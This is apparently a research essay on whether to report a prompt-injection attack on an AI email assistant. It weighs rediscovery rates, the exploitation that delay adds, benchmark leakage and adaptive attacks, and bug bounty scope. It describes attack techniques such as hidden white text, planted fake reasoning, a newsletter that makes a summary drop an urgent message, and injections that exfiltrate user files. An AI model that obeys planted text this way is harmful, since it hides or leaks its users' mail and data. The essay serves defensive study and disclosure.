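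trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in the count. A search for known phrases finds only known phrases, and Khodayari and colleagues themselves call their result a lower bound that may miss disguised or non-English attacks. They also accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends along with a page, without the checks they applied to the rest. Just over half of the confirmed injections were in headers. The search method also affects another of their findings, that 54 templates account for 95% of all cases. Attackers may well copy one another, but someone who wrote an original attack would have been less likely to turn up in this search at all.

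Google published a similar scan in April 2026. Its researchers searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for familiar phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions meant to keep AI agents away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Many of the malicious passages looked like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious passages increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found both harmless and malicious text.

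Google's scan also hints at how soon criminals would use an attack. Security researchers published working methods for stealing data through injection in 2025, and months later the scan found no significant use of them. If criminals were slow to adopt published attacks, they may not have been working hard to discover new ones. Google expects this to change because agents can now do more for whoever controls them and criminals can use agents to automate their own work.

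### Why so little confirmed harm is weak evidence

These are all counts of planted text. Neither Google nor Khodayari and colleagues traced a stolen file or a lost payment to an injection they had found. There may still have been victims, since Common Crawl doesn't contain anyone's email. A good injection also leaves the user with an ordinary-looking reply, so the mailbox's owner in the example would probably blame the building's manager for not writing.

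Exploitation is hard to date even for ordinary software, where investigators have decades of practice. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected 3,758 flaws with public evidence of exploitation but could date both the exploitation and a fix for only 590. After setting aside unreliable dates, they found 59 flaws whose evidence of exploitation came before the evidence of a fix, by a median of 7.6 days. The true gap is probably longer, because most of the exploitation dates record when a catalogue listed the flaw, which happens after someone has noticed an attack.

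An older study that they cite had better data. Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them, for 312 days on average. Once the flaws were public, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000-fold.

Someone who holds an injection attack has no such records, but the developer may have logs of what its agents read and did. A private report could therefore help the developer find past exploitation as well as prevent more of it, and it shouldn't cause the surge in attacks that can follow publication.

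### How often people rediscover software flaws

Governments also have to consider whether someone else will find a flaw they keep secret. Intelligence agencies withhold some software flaws so that they can break into foreign computers, but the same flaws leave their own citizens exposed. Two 2017 studies of how long such flaws stay secret reached quite different answers.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the private records of a group that finds unreported flaws and writes exploits for them. RAND gave the group the pseudonym Busby. The records covered 207 flaws in the products of 64 vendors between 2002 and 2016. The researchers divided the 14 years into intervals and measured the share of Busby's flaws that had become public by the end of each one. The median share was 0.87% for 90-day intervals, 2.8% for 180-day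 intervals and 5.7% for one-year intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%. Flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years.

Even within this study, the estimate depends on which statistic is used. If flaws became public at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean about 13% became public each year, more than twice the 5.7% figure. Ablon warned that changing the interval alone can greatly alter the result.

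In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used the records of software projects instead. They looked at 2,679 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. They included only flaws rated high or critical, plus medium ones for OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second, separate party reported it before the fix was public.

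| Software | Flaws | Rediscovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. The original version of the study put the annual rediscovery rate at 15% to 20%, as Naked Security reported, but the researchers corrected their figures after noticing that many of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

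The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. RAND measured how often flaws in one private collection became public, so a flaw that a criminal found and kept quiet about would still count as secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also notes that this measure doesn't quite match what worries critics of government secrecy. Herr and colleagues measured how often two parties reported the same flaw to the same vendor. This also leaves out criminals who keep quiet, but it does include cases where one researcher independently found what another already knew.

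The flaws also differed. Busby chose ones useful for breaking into computers, which may be harder to find than the typical browser flaw. Chrome and Android attract many researchers who hope for a bounty and often use similar tools. Figures from the bounty company Bugcrowd suggest that easier flaws are rediscovered more often, with rates of 16.9% for the most serious flaws and 28.1% for those one level below.

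Herr and colleagues could see rediscoveries only until the fix appeared, since few people report a flaw that everyone knows about. This should have made their rediscovery rate too low, yet it is still the higher of the two. On the other hand, some of their rediscoveries may not have been independent, because when a well-known researcher finds a flaw in a neglected part of a program, others look there too.

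In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues later studied more than 31,000 reports about Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. In the versions that ordinary people use, bug hunters had rediscovered 8.63% of Chromium's flaws and 9.27% of Firefox's. Fixes took an average of 81 days for Chromium and 74 days for Firefox.

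We can compare these results by converting each to the constant monthly rediscovery rate that would produce it. If a share *q* of flaws is rediscovered within *m* months, that rate is −ln(1 − *q*)/*m*.

| Result | Share rediscovered | Implied monthly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon, 90 days | 0.87% | 0.3% |
| Ablon, one year | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Atefi and colleagues, Chromium, until the fix | 8.63% | about 3% |
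| Atefi and colleagues, Firefox, until the fix | 9.27% | about 4% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome, first month | 6.9% | 7% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android, first month | 13.9% | 15% |

The highest estimate is about 50 times the lowest. The first-month figures probably overstate the long-run rate, because rediscoveries cluster soon after the first report. RAND's figures are probably too low for this purpose, because they exclude anyone who found a flaw and told nobody.

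### What changes when the attack is plain language

Nobody has run a comparable study on injection attacks. They should be easier to find than software flaws, because anyone who can write a persuasive email can try, and the text they write is itself the exploit. For software flaws, even Busby's experts needed up to a month to write most of their exploits.

What counts as finding the same attack is also less clear. Hardly anyone will independently write the same newsletter word for word, but any text that uses the same technique will do, and a criminal may have found that technique on another company's agent. In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. The holder should therefore estimate how quickly others will find the technique on any product.

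The Arena provides some evidence on this. Dziemian and colleagues grouped the successful attacks by similar wording and found five templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes. Four templates each came from a single participant, including the simulation template, which succeeded 63 times. Nine participants used the fifth, which opens with harmless material such as a job application.

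In a contest where 464 participants attacked the same scenarios for money, four of the five widely working templates had only one finder. This suggests that a good template can stay private for at least a few weeks. But with only five templates, the 95% interval for the share with more than one finder runs from 4% to 62%, too wide for a firm estimate. The method also overcounts single finders, because two people who had the same idea but worded it differently would end up in different groups. Dziemian and colleagues point out that the nine participants who shared a template may have known it from elsewhere.

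Secrets look much less safe if we sort attacks by technique instead of wording. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the strategy behind each attempt, then grouped the labels into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, which appeared in almost 14,000 entries, was to plant fake reasoning, apparently the same technique that GPT-Red found. We don't know how many participants thought of it, or whether GPT-Red had learned it from human examples. Still, anyone who keeps such a general technique secret should assume that others already have it.

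### AI-assisted attackers

The 2017 studies describe a time when people searched for flaws by hand or with tools that fed random data to programs. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examines what has happened since language models became good at finding flaws. CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, gained 89,749 records between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 records credited 2.6 times as many different finders, and 70% of the credits went to people who had never received one before. Serious flaws at least ten years old surfaced between 6 and 11 times as often as in 2025. Some of the flaws that Busby expected to keep for years might be found sooner today.

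Collisions have also become a practical problem. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and someone tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. The Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they found with a language model as already public, presumably because they expect someone else's model to find it soon afterwards.

The same reasoning applies to injections, perhaps more strongly. A criminal with an automated attacker like GPT-Red could try thousands of texts against an assistant in the time it takes a person to write a few. Many criminals with similar tools would tend to find similar attacks. Keeping the best models from criminals would help only for a while. Lbath and colleagues found that models anyone can download took about 10 months to match the first systems that could find software flaws without human help.

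However, attacks on ordinary software haven't sped up measurably. For flaws that reached the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of publication, the median delay has been between two and five days every year since 2022. Criminals may not be using the new tools at scale, or may be using them in ways the list doesn't capture. The holder of an injection attack has reason to raise the estimated rate of rediscovery, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

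### A worked estimate

Suppose that nobody else has the attack today and that others find it at a constant rate of *r* a month. The chance that someone has found it after *u* months is then 1 − e^(−*ru*). If the finder starts using it at once, adding up that chance over *t* months gives the expected months of exploitation:

*t* − (1 − e^(−*rt*))/*r*

Take *r* as 0.1, between the first-month rates for Chrome and Android, and assume that the developer needs one month to fix the flaw. If the holder reports now, *t* is 1 and the expected exploitation is about 0.05 months, or a day and a half. If the holder waits six months first, *t* is 7 and the answer is about 1.97 months. The difference is 1.92 months, but a fix would have prevented only part of it. Multiplying by the share of exploitation that the fix would stop gives the months of exploitation that waiting really adds:

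| Rediscovery rate | Fix stops all | Fix stops half | Fix stops a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a month (RAND's annual figure) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 2% a month | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 10% a month | 1.92 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 50% a month (a guess for a general technique) | 4.85 | 2.42 | 0.48 |

To turn months into people, the holder has to add assumptions about the newsletter. The following are invented:

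- 100,000 people use the assistant on their mail.
- A criminal who has the attack sends it to 5% of them each month.
- It works 60% of the time.
- In 2% of the inboxes where it works, the owner misses an urgent message as a result.

That makes 60 missed messages for each month of exploitation. With a rediscovery rate of 10% and a fix that stops half the exploitation, six months of silence would add about 58 missed messages. At RAND's rate it would add about four, and at 50% a month about 145. If the attack forwarded private mail instead of hiding it, the last assumption, the share of successes that do harm, would rise from 2% to almost 100%.

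The least safe assumption is that nobody else has the attack yet. If criminals are already using it, users face one month of exploitation if it is reported now and seven if the report waits, a difference of six months whatever the value of *r*. With *r* at 0.1, a 10% chance that criminals are already using the attack raises the expected difference from 1.92 months to 2.33. If nobody else has it yet and criminals would need a month after finding it to put it to use, the difference falls from 1.92 months to 1.49.

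The exposure might also end without a report, because companies replace their models every few months and a new one may happen to resist the attack. If that happened after three months, keeping the attack secret would add only 0.36 months of exploitation, assuming the same rediscovery rate and a fix that would have stopped all of it. The holder can't count on this, since a design flaw in the software around the model would remain after the model was replaced.

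When *rt* is small, expected exploitation is close to *rt*²/2, so doubling the time roughly quadruples it. At a rate of 10% a month, waiting one month before reporting adds about 0.14 months of exploitation, or four days, while waiting six months adds almost 14 times as much.

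## Working out what a report costs the test

Delaying a report harms users, but reporting leaves testers with one fewer attack that the developer hasn't seen. How much they lose depends mostly on what the developer does with the report and on how many similar attacks the testers have left.

### How a developer uses up an attack

Once a filter blocks the newsletter's wording, running that newsletter again shows only whether the filter is on. Newsletters with other wordings are still good test items.

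Training on a reported attack has a wider effect. Shi and colleagues describe how Google prepared the training data for Gemini 2.5, starting with simulated conversations in which the model used tools and had access to private information. Automated attackers wrote a small number of working injections, and a language model given these as examples wrote thousands more, in other styles and for other situations. To get a good answer to each one, the researchers ran the model again with a warning not to reveal private information. They kept the answers in which it ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, then trained the model on them. A developer who starts this process with the reported newsletter gets thousands of variations, some of which may resemble attacks that the tester never reported.

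The developer's staff can also learn the technique. Once they know that white text on a white background works, they can look for other ways to hide text, and they will remember the idea when they build the next product. They may not need the newsletter to do any of this. OpenAI reports that a few examples or a general description of a strategy can steer GPT-Red's attacks, so a one-sentence summary might be enough to generate hundreds of training examples.

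None of this guarantees that users are safer. OpenAI also warns that collections of attacks from human testers and real incidents are small, and that models quickly overfit to their patterns. In the worst case, the model learns to recognise the newsletter and little else, and the tester has given up a test item for almost no protection.

### Telling a leak from an improvement

An assistant's attack success rate may fall after a report because the developer prepared for the test or because the developer made the assistant harder to hijack. The test becomes weaker evidence only in the first case. If the developer strips invisible text from all incoming mail, for example, every attack that relies on invisible text will fail, and the lower rate accurately reflects the assistant's improved resistance.

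A tester with many attacks can separate the two effects by choosing at random which ones to report. Suppose the attacks succeed 20% of the time on average. After the report and an update, the reported ones succeed 1% of the time and the others 8%. Both groups were alike until the developer saw one of them, so the 12-point fall among the unreported attacks is real improvement, and the extra seven points among the reported ones are leakage. If the tester had reported the most dangerous attacks first, the groups would have differed from the start and the comparison wouldn't work.

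Even the 12 points apply only to attacks of the same kind. If the reported and unreported attacks use the same few techniques, the developer has learned something about the unreported ones too. That protects users against those techniques, but it doesn't show how the assistant would handle a new one.

Google's results for Gemini show how hard it is to avoid this problem. Google tested the old attacks fairly carefully, using 1,799 prompts with five tools that it had left out of the training. The attacks' success rate fell by 74 percentage points from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5. But with attacks that adapted to the new model, Shi and colleagues measured an average fall of only 47 points. The two tests used different scenarios, so the difference shows only roughly how much the old attacks overstated the model's robustness. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness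 if they had used only the old attacks.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 vary even more with the choice of attacks. The model resisted every human attack in the Arena's benchmark, and the one recorded success was a grading error. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, just under 4% succeeded. OpenAI also kept back the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each area of use, and everything involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of these attacks.

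Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol within fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, in figures Schneier quoted. This is hard to compare with OpenAI's perfect score because allowing fifteen attempts raises the rate, and the two companies may not have used the same attacks. OpenAI counts the Arena attacks as held out, although Gray Swan had given it the ones that targeted OpenAI's own models.

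### How far old attacks can mislead

In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* compared old and new attacks on one model, Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison used AgentDojo, whose four simulated environments cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack.

Testers from CAISI and UK AISI used a random selection of the office tasks to develop new attacks, then tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the three other environments, which the testers had not developed them for.

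Holding out tasks guards against attacks that work only on the tasks they were written for, but it doesn't explain why the old attacks did so badly. Anthropic may have trained on them or on something similar. But the testers also designed the new attacks to beat this model, which would have raised the success rate even without such training. The 70-point gap is therefore better read as an upper limit on the leak's effect than as an estimate of it.

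Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing against attacks that other researchers had already published. Nasr's team instead adapted its attacks to each defence. Some of its programs revised a text after each failure, others learned by trial and error, and more than 500 people attacked the defences in a competition.

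| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
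| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76% (95% if the attacker knows the design) |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded about 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. In a selection of scenarios, the automated search broke 69%, while the human participants together broke all of them.

These are worst-case figures. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and gave the search access to each detector's confidence scores, which an ordinary criminal couldn't see. An adaptive attack would also beat a fixed one even if no developer had ever seen the fixed one. But the results make it hard to trust a near-zero score on published attacks.

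In later studies, adaptive attacks also succeed more often than fixed ones, but the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on two small models. On the Qwen model, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On the Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the best defences against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50.0% of the time.

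Some defences withstood adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) examined five that had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks, and its adaptive attacks got through all but Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups, meant to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but ordinary software that checked replies before the user received them let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

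Reporting an attack loses less evidence when a software rule provides the protection. A rule that prevents the assistant from hiding urgent messages works however the newsletter is worded, so it matters little whether the developer has seen it. The loss is greater when the test is meant to measure the model's own judgement.

The problem persists with newer models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that the Arena's old attacks now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then had 16 AI agents work together on new attacks, sharing notes and making up to 320 attempts in each scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the agents hijacked another copy of Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, in 34 of 100 scenarios. Weaker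 Gemini models, limited to 150 attempts, almost never hijacked it.

The goals in these 100 scenarios were random and often harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure, and the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model. The 34% therefore does not measure the risk to someone's mailbox. But a tester who had only the old Arena attacks, or only a weak attacker, would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was nearly impossible to hijack.

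### Why a secret test still wears out

Even if the tester reports no attacks and gives the developer only scores, the test can still leak information, because the developer can use those scores to choose between versions of the assistant.

Say the developer submits ten versions, each of which falls for 8% of unseen attacks. On a test of 50 secret attacks, their scores will differ by luck, and the lowest of the ten will be about 2.7% on average. If the developer releases that version and quotes its score, the quoted figure will be about a third of the true rate, even though nobody at the company has seen any of the attacks. This assumes the ten results are independent. Similar versions tend to fail on the same attacks, which would make the error smaller.

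Statisticians call this overfitting to the holdout, the data they set aside for a final check. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates it with a cartoon about jelly beans. Anyone who tests enough colours for a link with acne will eventually find one that seems linked.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect with artificial data. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 attributes each, labelled every record at random, and put half of the records in a holdout. Their simulated analyst picked attributes that seemed related to the label in both halves, then combined 500 of them into a rule for predicting the label. The labels were random, so no rule could be expected to be right more than half the time on new records. Yet the rule scored over 63% on the holdout, because the analyst had already used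 the holdout to choose the attributes.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the holdout. It compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout and answers as follows:

- If the two differ by no more than a threshold *T*, give or take some random noise, it returns the training result.
- Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.

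When the two results are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. The program stops answering when the budget is used up. For a holdout of *n* items, the budget can grow almost as fast as *n*². *The Generic Holdout* compares this with ordinary reuse, where the number of questions the data can support grows only in proportion to *n*.

A tester could apply the same idea by giving the developer one set of attacks and keeping another. As long as attacks from both sets succeeded at similar rates, the tester would say only that the rates were similar. But 50 attacks are far too few for the mathematical guarantees; Dwork and colleagues had 10,000 records in their holdout. They also assumed that future cases would come from the same source as the old ones, whereas attackers deliberately change their methods. With a small set, the tester can at least run the test rarely and report a rounded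 score, which reveals much less than a list of the attacks that succeeded.

### Logs and new models

Testing a secret attack on a hosted model sends the attack's text to the company it is being kept from. The company's logs may then contain both the attack and the reply showing that it worked. OpenAI says developers' training material includes real attacks on products in use, so a secret attack could end up in training data even if no one meant to cheat.

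Before the first run, the tester should check the current data terms for the particular service and type of account to find out how long the company keeps inputs and whether it may train on them. The tester should also look for exceptions covering text that a safety system flags, since such a system should flag a working injection. If the terms are unsuitable, the tester may be able to negotiate an agreement that excludes the test from logging. Running a downloaded model locally avoids the problem.

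Competitions have this problem too. Participants in the Arena attacked commercial models through the companies' services, so even the attacks Gray Swan withheld had presumably passed through the companies' computers.

Attacks can also lose their value as tests without any leak. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the Arena's attacks, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the benchmark that Gray Swan built from such attacks. Some of this must be real improvement, but once the attacks' success rate is close to zero on every new model, they no longer help distinguish between models.

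Whole techniques also become outdated. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tried RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published methods for training a model to write injections, and neither found a successful attack on the leading models. Kurakin and colleagues note that RL-Hammer had worked on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 less than a year earlier.

Some attacks stay useful for longer than others. Those that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked widely on other models, while Dziemian and colleagues found that none of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, one of the easier models to break, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that succeeds only against weak models will probably soon be useless as a test. A tester who keeps the newsletter secret for next year's measurement leaves users exposed in the meantime, and the attack may no longer work by then.

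### A set of 200 attacks

Suppose a tester holds 200 attacks and reports 150 of them, chosen at random. After the developer's next update, the reported attacks succeed 1% of the time and the unreported ones 8%. Someone who runs the full set will measure

(150 × 1% + 50 × 8%) / 200 = 2.75%.

That is about a third of the 8% rate for unseen attacks of the same kind. The usual confidence interval doesn't correct the error. For example, six successes in 200 attempts give a 95% Wilson interval of 1.4% to 6.4%, which excludes the true rate of 8%.

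Scoring only the 50 unreported attacks removes this bias, but the result is less precise. The table gives the 95% interval when 8% of the attacks succeed:

| Unseen attacks in the test | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 5.0% to 12.6% |
| 100 | 8 | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| 50 | 4 | 3.2% to 18.8% |
| 25 | 2 | 2.2% to 25.0% |

Reporting 150 of the 200 attacks doubles the width of the interval, from about 7.6 to 15.7 percentage points. Reporting another 25 would add seven more points, almost as much as the first 150 did. The early reports widen the interval only slightly, and later ones widen it more as fewer attacks remain.

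Whether the wider interval matters depends on what the tester wants to know. With 50 attacks, a tester who measures an 8% failure rate can conclude that the agent probably fails less than 20% of the time. But even 200 attacks are barely enough to distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 5%.

The intervals also assume that each attack is a separate piece of evidence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. A standard correction for such repetition replaces the number of attacks, *n*, with a smaller effective number:

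*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of related attacks in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 if the results are unrelated to 1 if the attacks always succeed or fail together. Fifty attacks in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, provide only as much information as about 17 independent attacks. The interval around 8% then runs from 1.7% to 30%.

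A tester with five versions of a trick loses little by reporting one and keeping the other four, provided the developer doesn't learn the trick from the one reported. The tester loses more by reporting the only example of a technique. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that robustness depends on the worst case, so a test that leaves out a technique can make an agent look safer than it is, however thoroughly it covers the others.

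### What one secret attack is worth

We can learn very little from the newsletter alone. Even if we treat it as a random draw from all unseen attacks, the 95% interval for their success rate is 0% to 79% if it fails and 21% to 100% if it succeeds.

Suppose the tester wants to know whether the assistant falls for 8% of unseen attacks or only 2%. The newsletter would have a 92% chance of failing in the first case and a 98% chance in the second, so a failure would multiply the odds in favour of the 2% rate by just 1.07. A success would multiply the odds in favour of the 8% rate by four, but even at that rate the newsletter would succeed only about one time in 12.

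A single run may not even show whether this attack works. When CAISI tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Repeating the newsletter attack would give the tester a better estimate of how often it works, but no more information about other attacks.

One attack adds very little to a larger set. Removing one of 200 independent attacks widens the interval around 8% by about 0.02 percentage points, which is too small to matter to anyone deciding whether an agent is safe enough to use.

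A single attack can prove that an agent is vulnerable, and the tester already has that proof before reporting it. The notes on the version, date and result stay valid after the developer sees the attack. The tester loses only the chance to try the same attack on a later version whose developer hasn't prepared for it.

That chance is most valuable when the attack is the only one known to work on an otherwise robust agent. Even then, the attack can only test whether one weakness remains, and it may fail on a new model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an unfamiliar format. Someone who holds one newsletter therefore loses almost no evidence by reporting it, but someone who reports all 200 varied attacks can't measure the rate for unseen attacks until somebody writes new ones.

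## Choosing where to report and on what terms

Someone who decides to report the newsletter attack needs a company that will read the report, act on it, and let the finder talk about it afterwards. AI companies classify injection attacks differently and pay anything from $100 to tens of thousands of dollars for reports of them. Some want finders to stay silent indefinitely.

### Who can repair an email assistant

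An email assistant usually combines parts from several companies. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the language model, which chooses actions, from the framework, which carries them out, and the email service, which stores the messages. The company that sells the assistant chooses these parts and sets its permissions, so it should normally receive the report first. It can strip out hidden text or add a list of unread messages even if another company trained the model.

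The model's developer can only make the model harder to deceive, but that would help every product built on it. If the newsletter also works on other assistants that use the same model, the developer should get a report too. An embargo is harder to keep when several companies know, so someone with one attack may prefer to report to the seller first.

### What the largest programmes accept

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that explicitly covers injection attacks. An attack qualifies if a third party's text can hijack a victim's agent at least half the time and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Jailbreaks don't qualify, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for them.

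OpenAI may move a report from its safety programme to its older Security Bug Bounty, which can change the reward a great deal. The safety programme paid up to $7,500 at launch, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the security programme now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent relied on two conventional flaws, so a similar find today would probably belong in the security programme.

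In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a bounty for Google's AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections were out of scope. But the same article lists attacks that Google does pay for, including those that change a victim's account or data and those that leak sensitive information without the user's approval, and prompt injection is an obvious way to do either.

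Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered its AI products before the new programme, were clearer about which attacks qualified. Google accepted injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account. It rejected attempts to get false or offensive content out of a model in the attacker's own session. The new programme seems to keep this distinction. Google pays for certain kinds of harm that follow when a model obeys planted text, but not for the obedience alone. It also paid for an injection attack on one of its coding agents.

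Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. Anthropic's May 2026 policy covers flaws in its infrastructure and code but not problems with "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, which go to a separate email address. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so a finder has to go by precedent, and the precedents are mixed. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes how the researcher Wunderwuzzi used an injection to make Claude upload a user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic first classed the report as a model safety issue, then acknowledged that data theft of this kind was in scope.

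| Programme | Injections it covers | What it leaves out | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Those that hijack a victim's agent at least half the time and do harm or leak data | Jailbreaks | $7,500 at launch |
| Google, AI products | Those that change a victim's account or data, or leak data | Attacks that only affect what the model writes | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| Anthropic | Not named; data theft accepted in practice | Jailbreaks and other problems with model content | No scale in the policy |

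Google's AI bug bounty pays up to $30,000 with multipliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google reserves the top base reward for attacks that change a victim's account or data in its most important products, which include Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications. It pays up to $15,000 for attacks that steal data from the same products.

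Microsoft revised the AI parts of its bounty rules more often than any other company surveyed in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025). It has a separate severity scale for flaws in AI systems, and most of its revisions concerned how it evaluates and pays for those flaws. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, Microsoft is also extending its bounty to all its products and to other companies' code. That should help someone who finds an injection in a product no earlier bounty covered, but they still have to look up how Microsoft would grade it.

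The newsletter would be a borderline case in several of these programmes because it makes a summary leave out a message but doesn't delete or send anything. Google's older rules also covered injections into tools whose output feeds decisions that directly affect users, which describes a morning summary fairly well. Under the newer list, a reviewer could dismiss the attack as a content problem. A variant that makes the assistant archive the manager's message would clearly change the mailbox. The holder should check whether such a variant works on the test account before writing the report, because it affects both how much harm the flaw can do and the size of the reward.

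### Vendors with no rules for AI

Most assistants come from smaller companies. Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI, and found that 96 (36%) had no channel for outside reports. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The share without a channel was 8% among companies that develop models and 68% among data science platforms.

They also report that prompt injection was in scope in 71% of the polic mentions of it, or 10 of 14. Ten is about 4% of the 264 companies. The other four mentions excluded it, and the remaining policies didn't address it. The study ends in August 2025, before Google's AI programme and OpenAI's safety bounty existed.

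A company that has never heard of prompt injection, or whose policy doesn't mention it, may still accept a report that a stranger can read its customers' mail. Piao and colleagues found that where policies described AI flaws by the protection they broke, such as unauthorised access to data, 29 of 32 mentions were in scope, compared with 3 of 11 for jailbreaks. Someone reporting an attack that leaks mail should therefore describe the leak in the report's first line and explain the injection afterwards.

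Someone who can't find a policy can check the company's website for a security.txt file, which many firms use to list a security contact. If there is none, or nobody answers, CERT/CC can try to reach the company. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, welcome the tool but warn that it depends on developers choosing to take part.

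### The dispute over confidentiality

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, mainly object to the secrecy that companies demand from people who report jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer ten questions on dangerous biology and chemistry. Participants had to accept a non-disclosure agreement covering all their prompts, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's equivalent programme forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks, even ones that have been fixed, without the company's consent.

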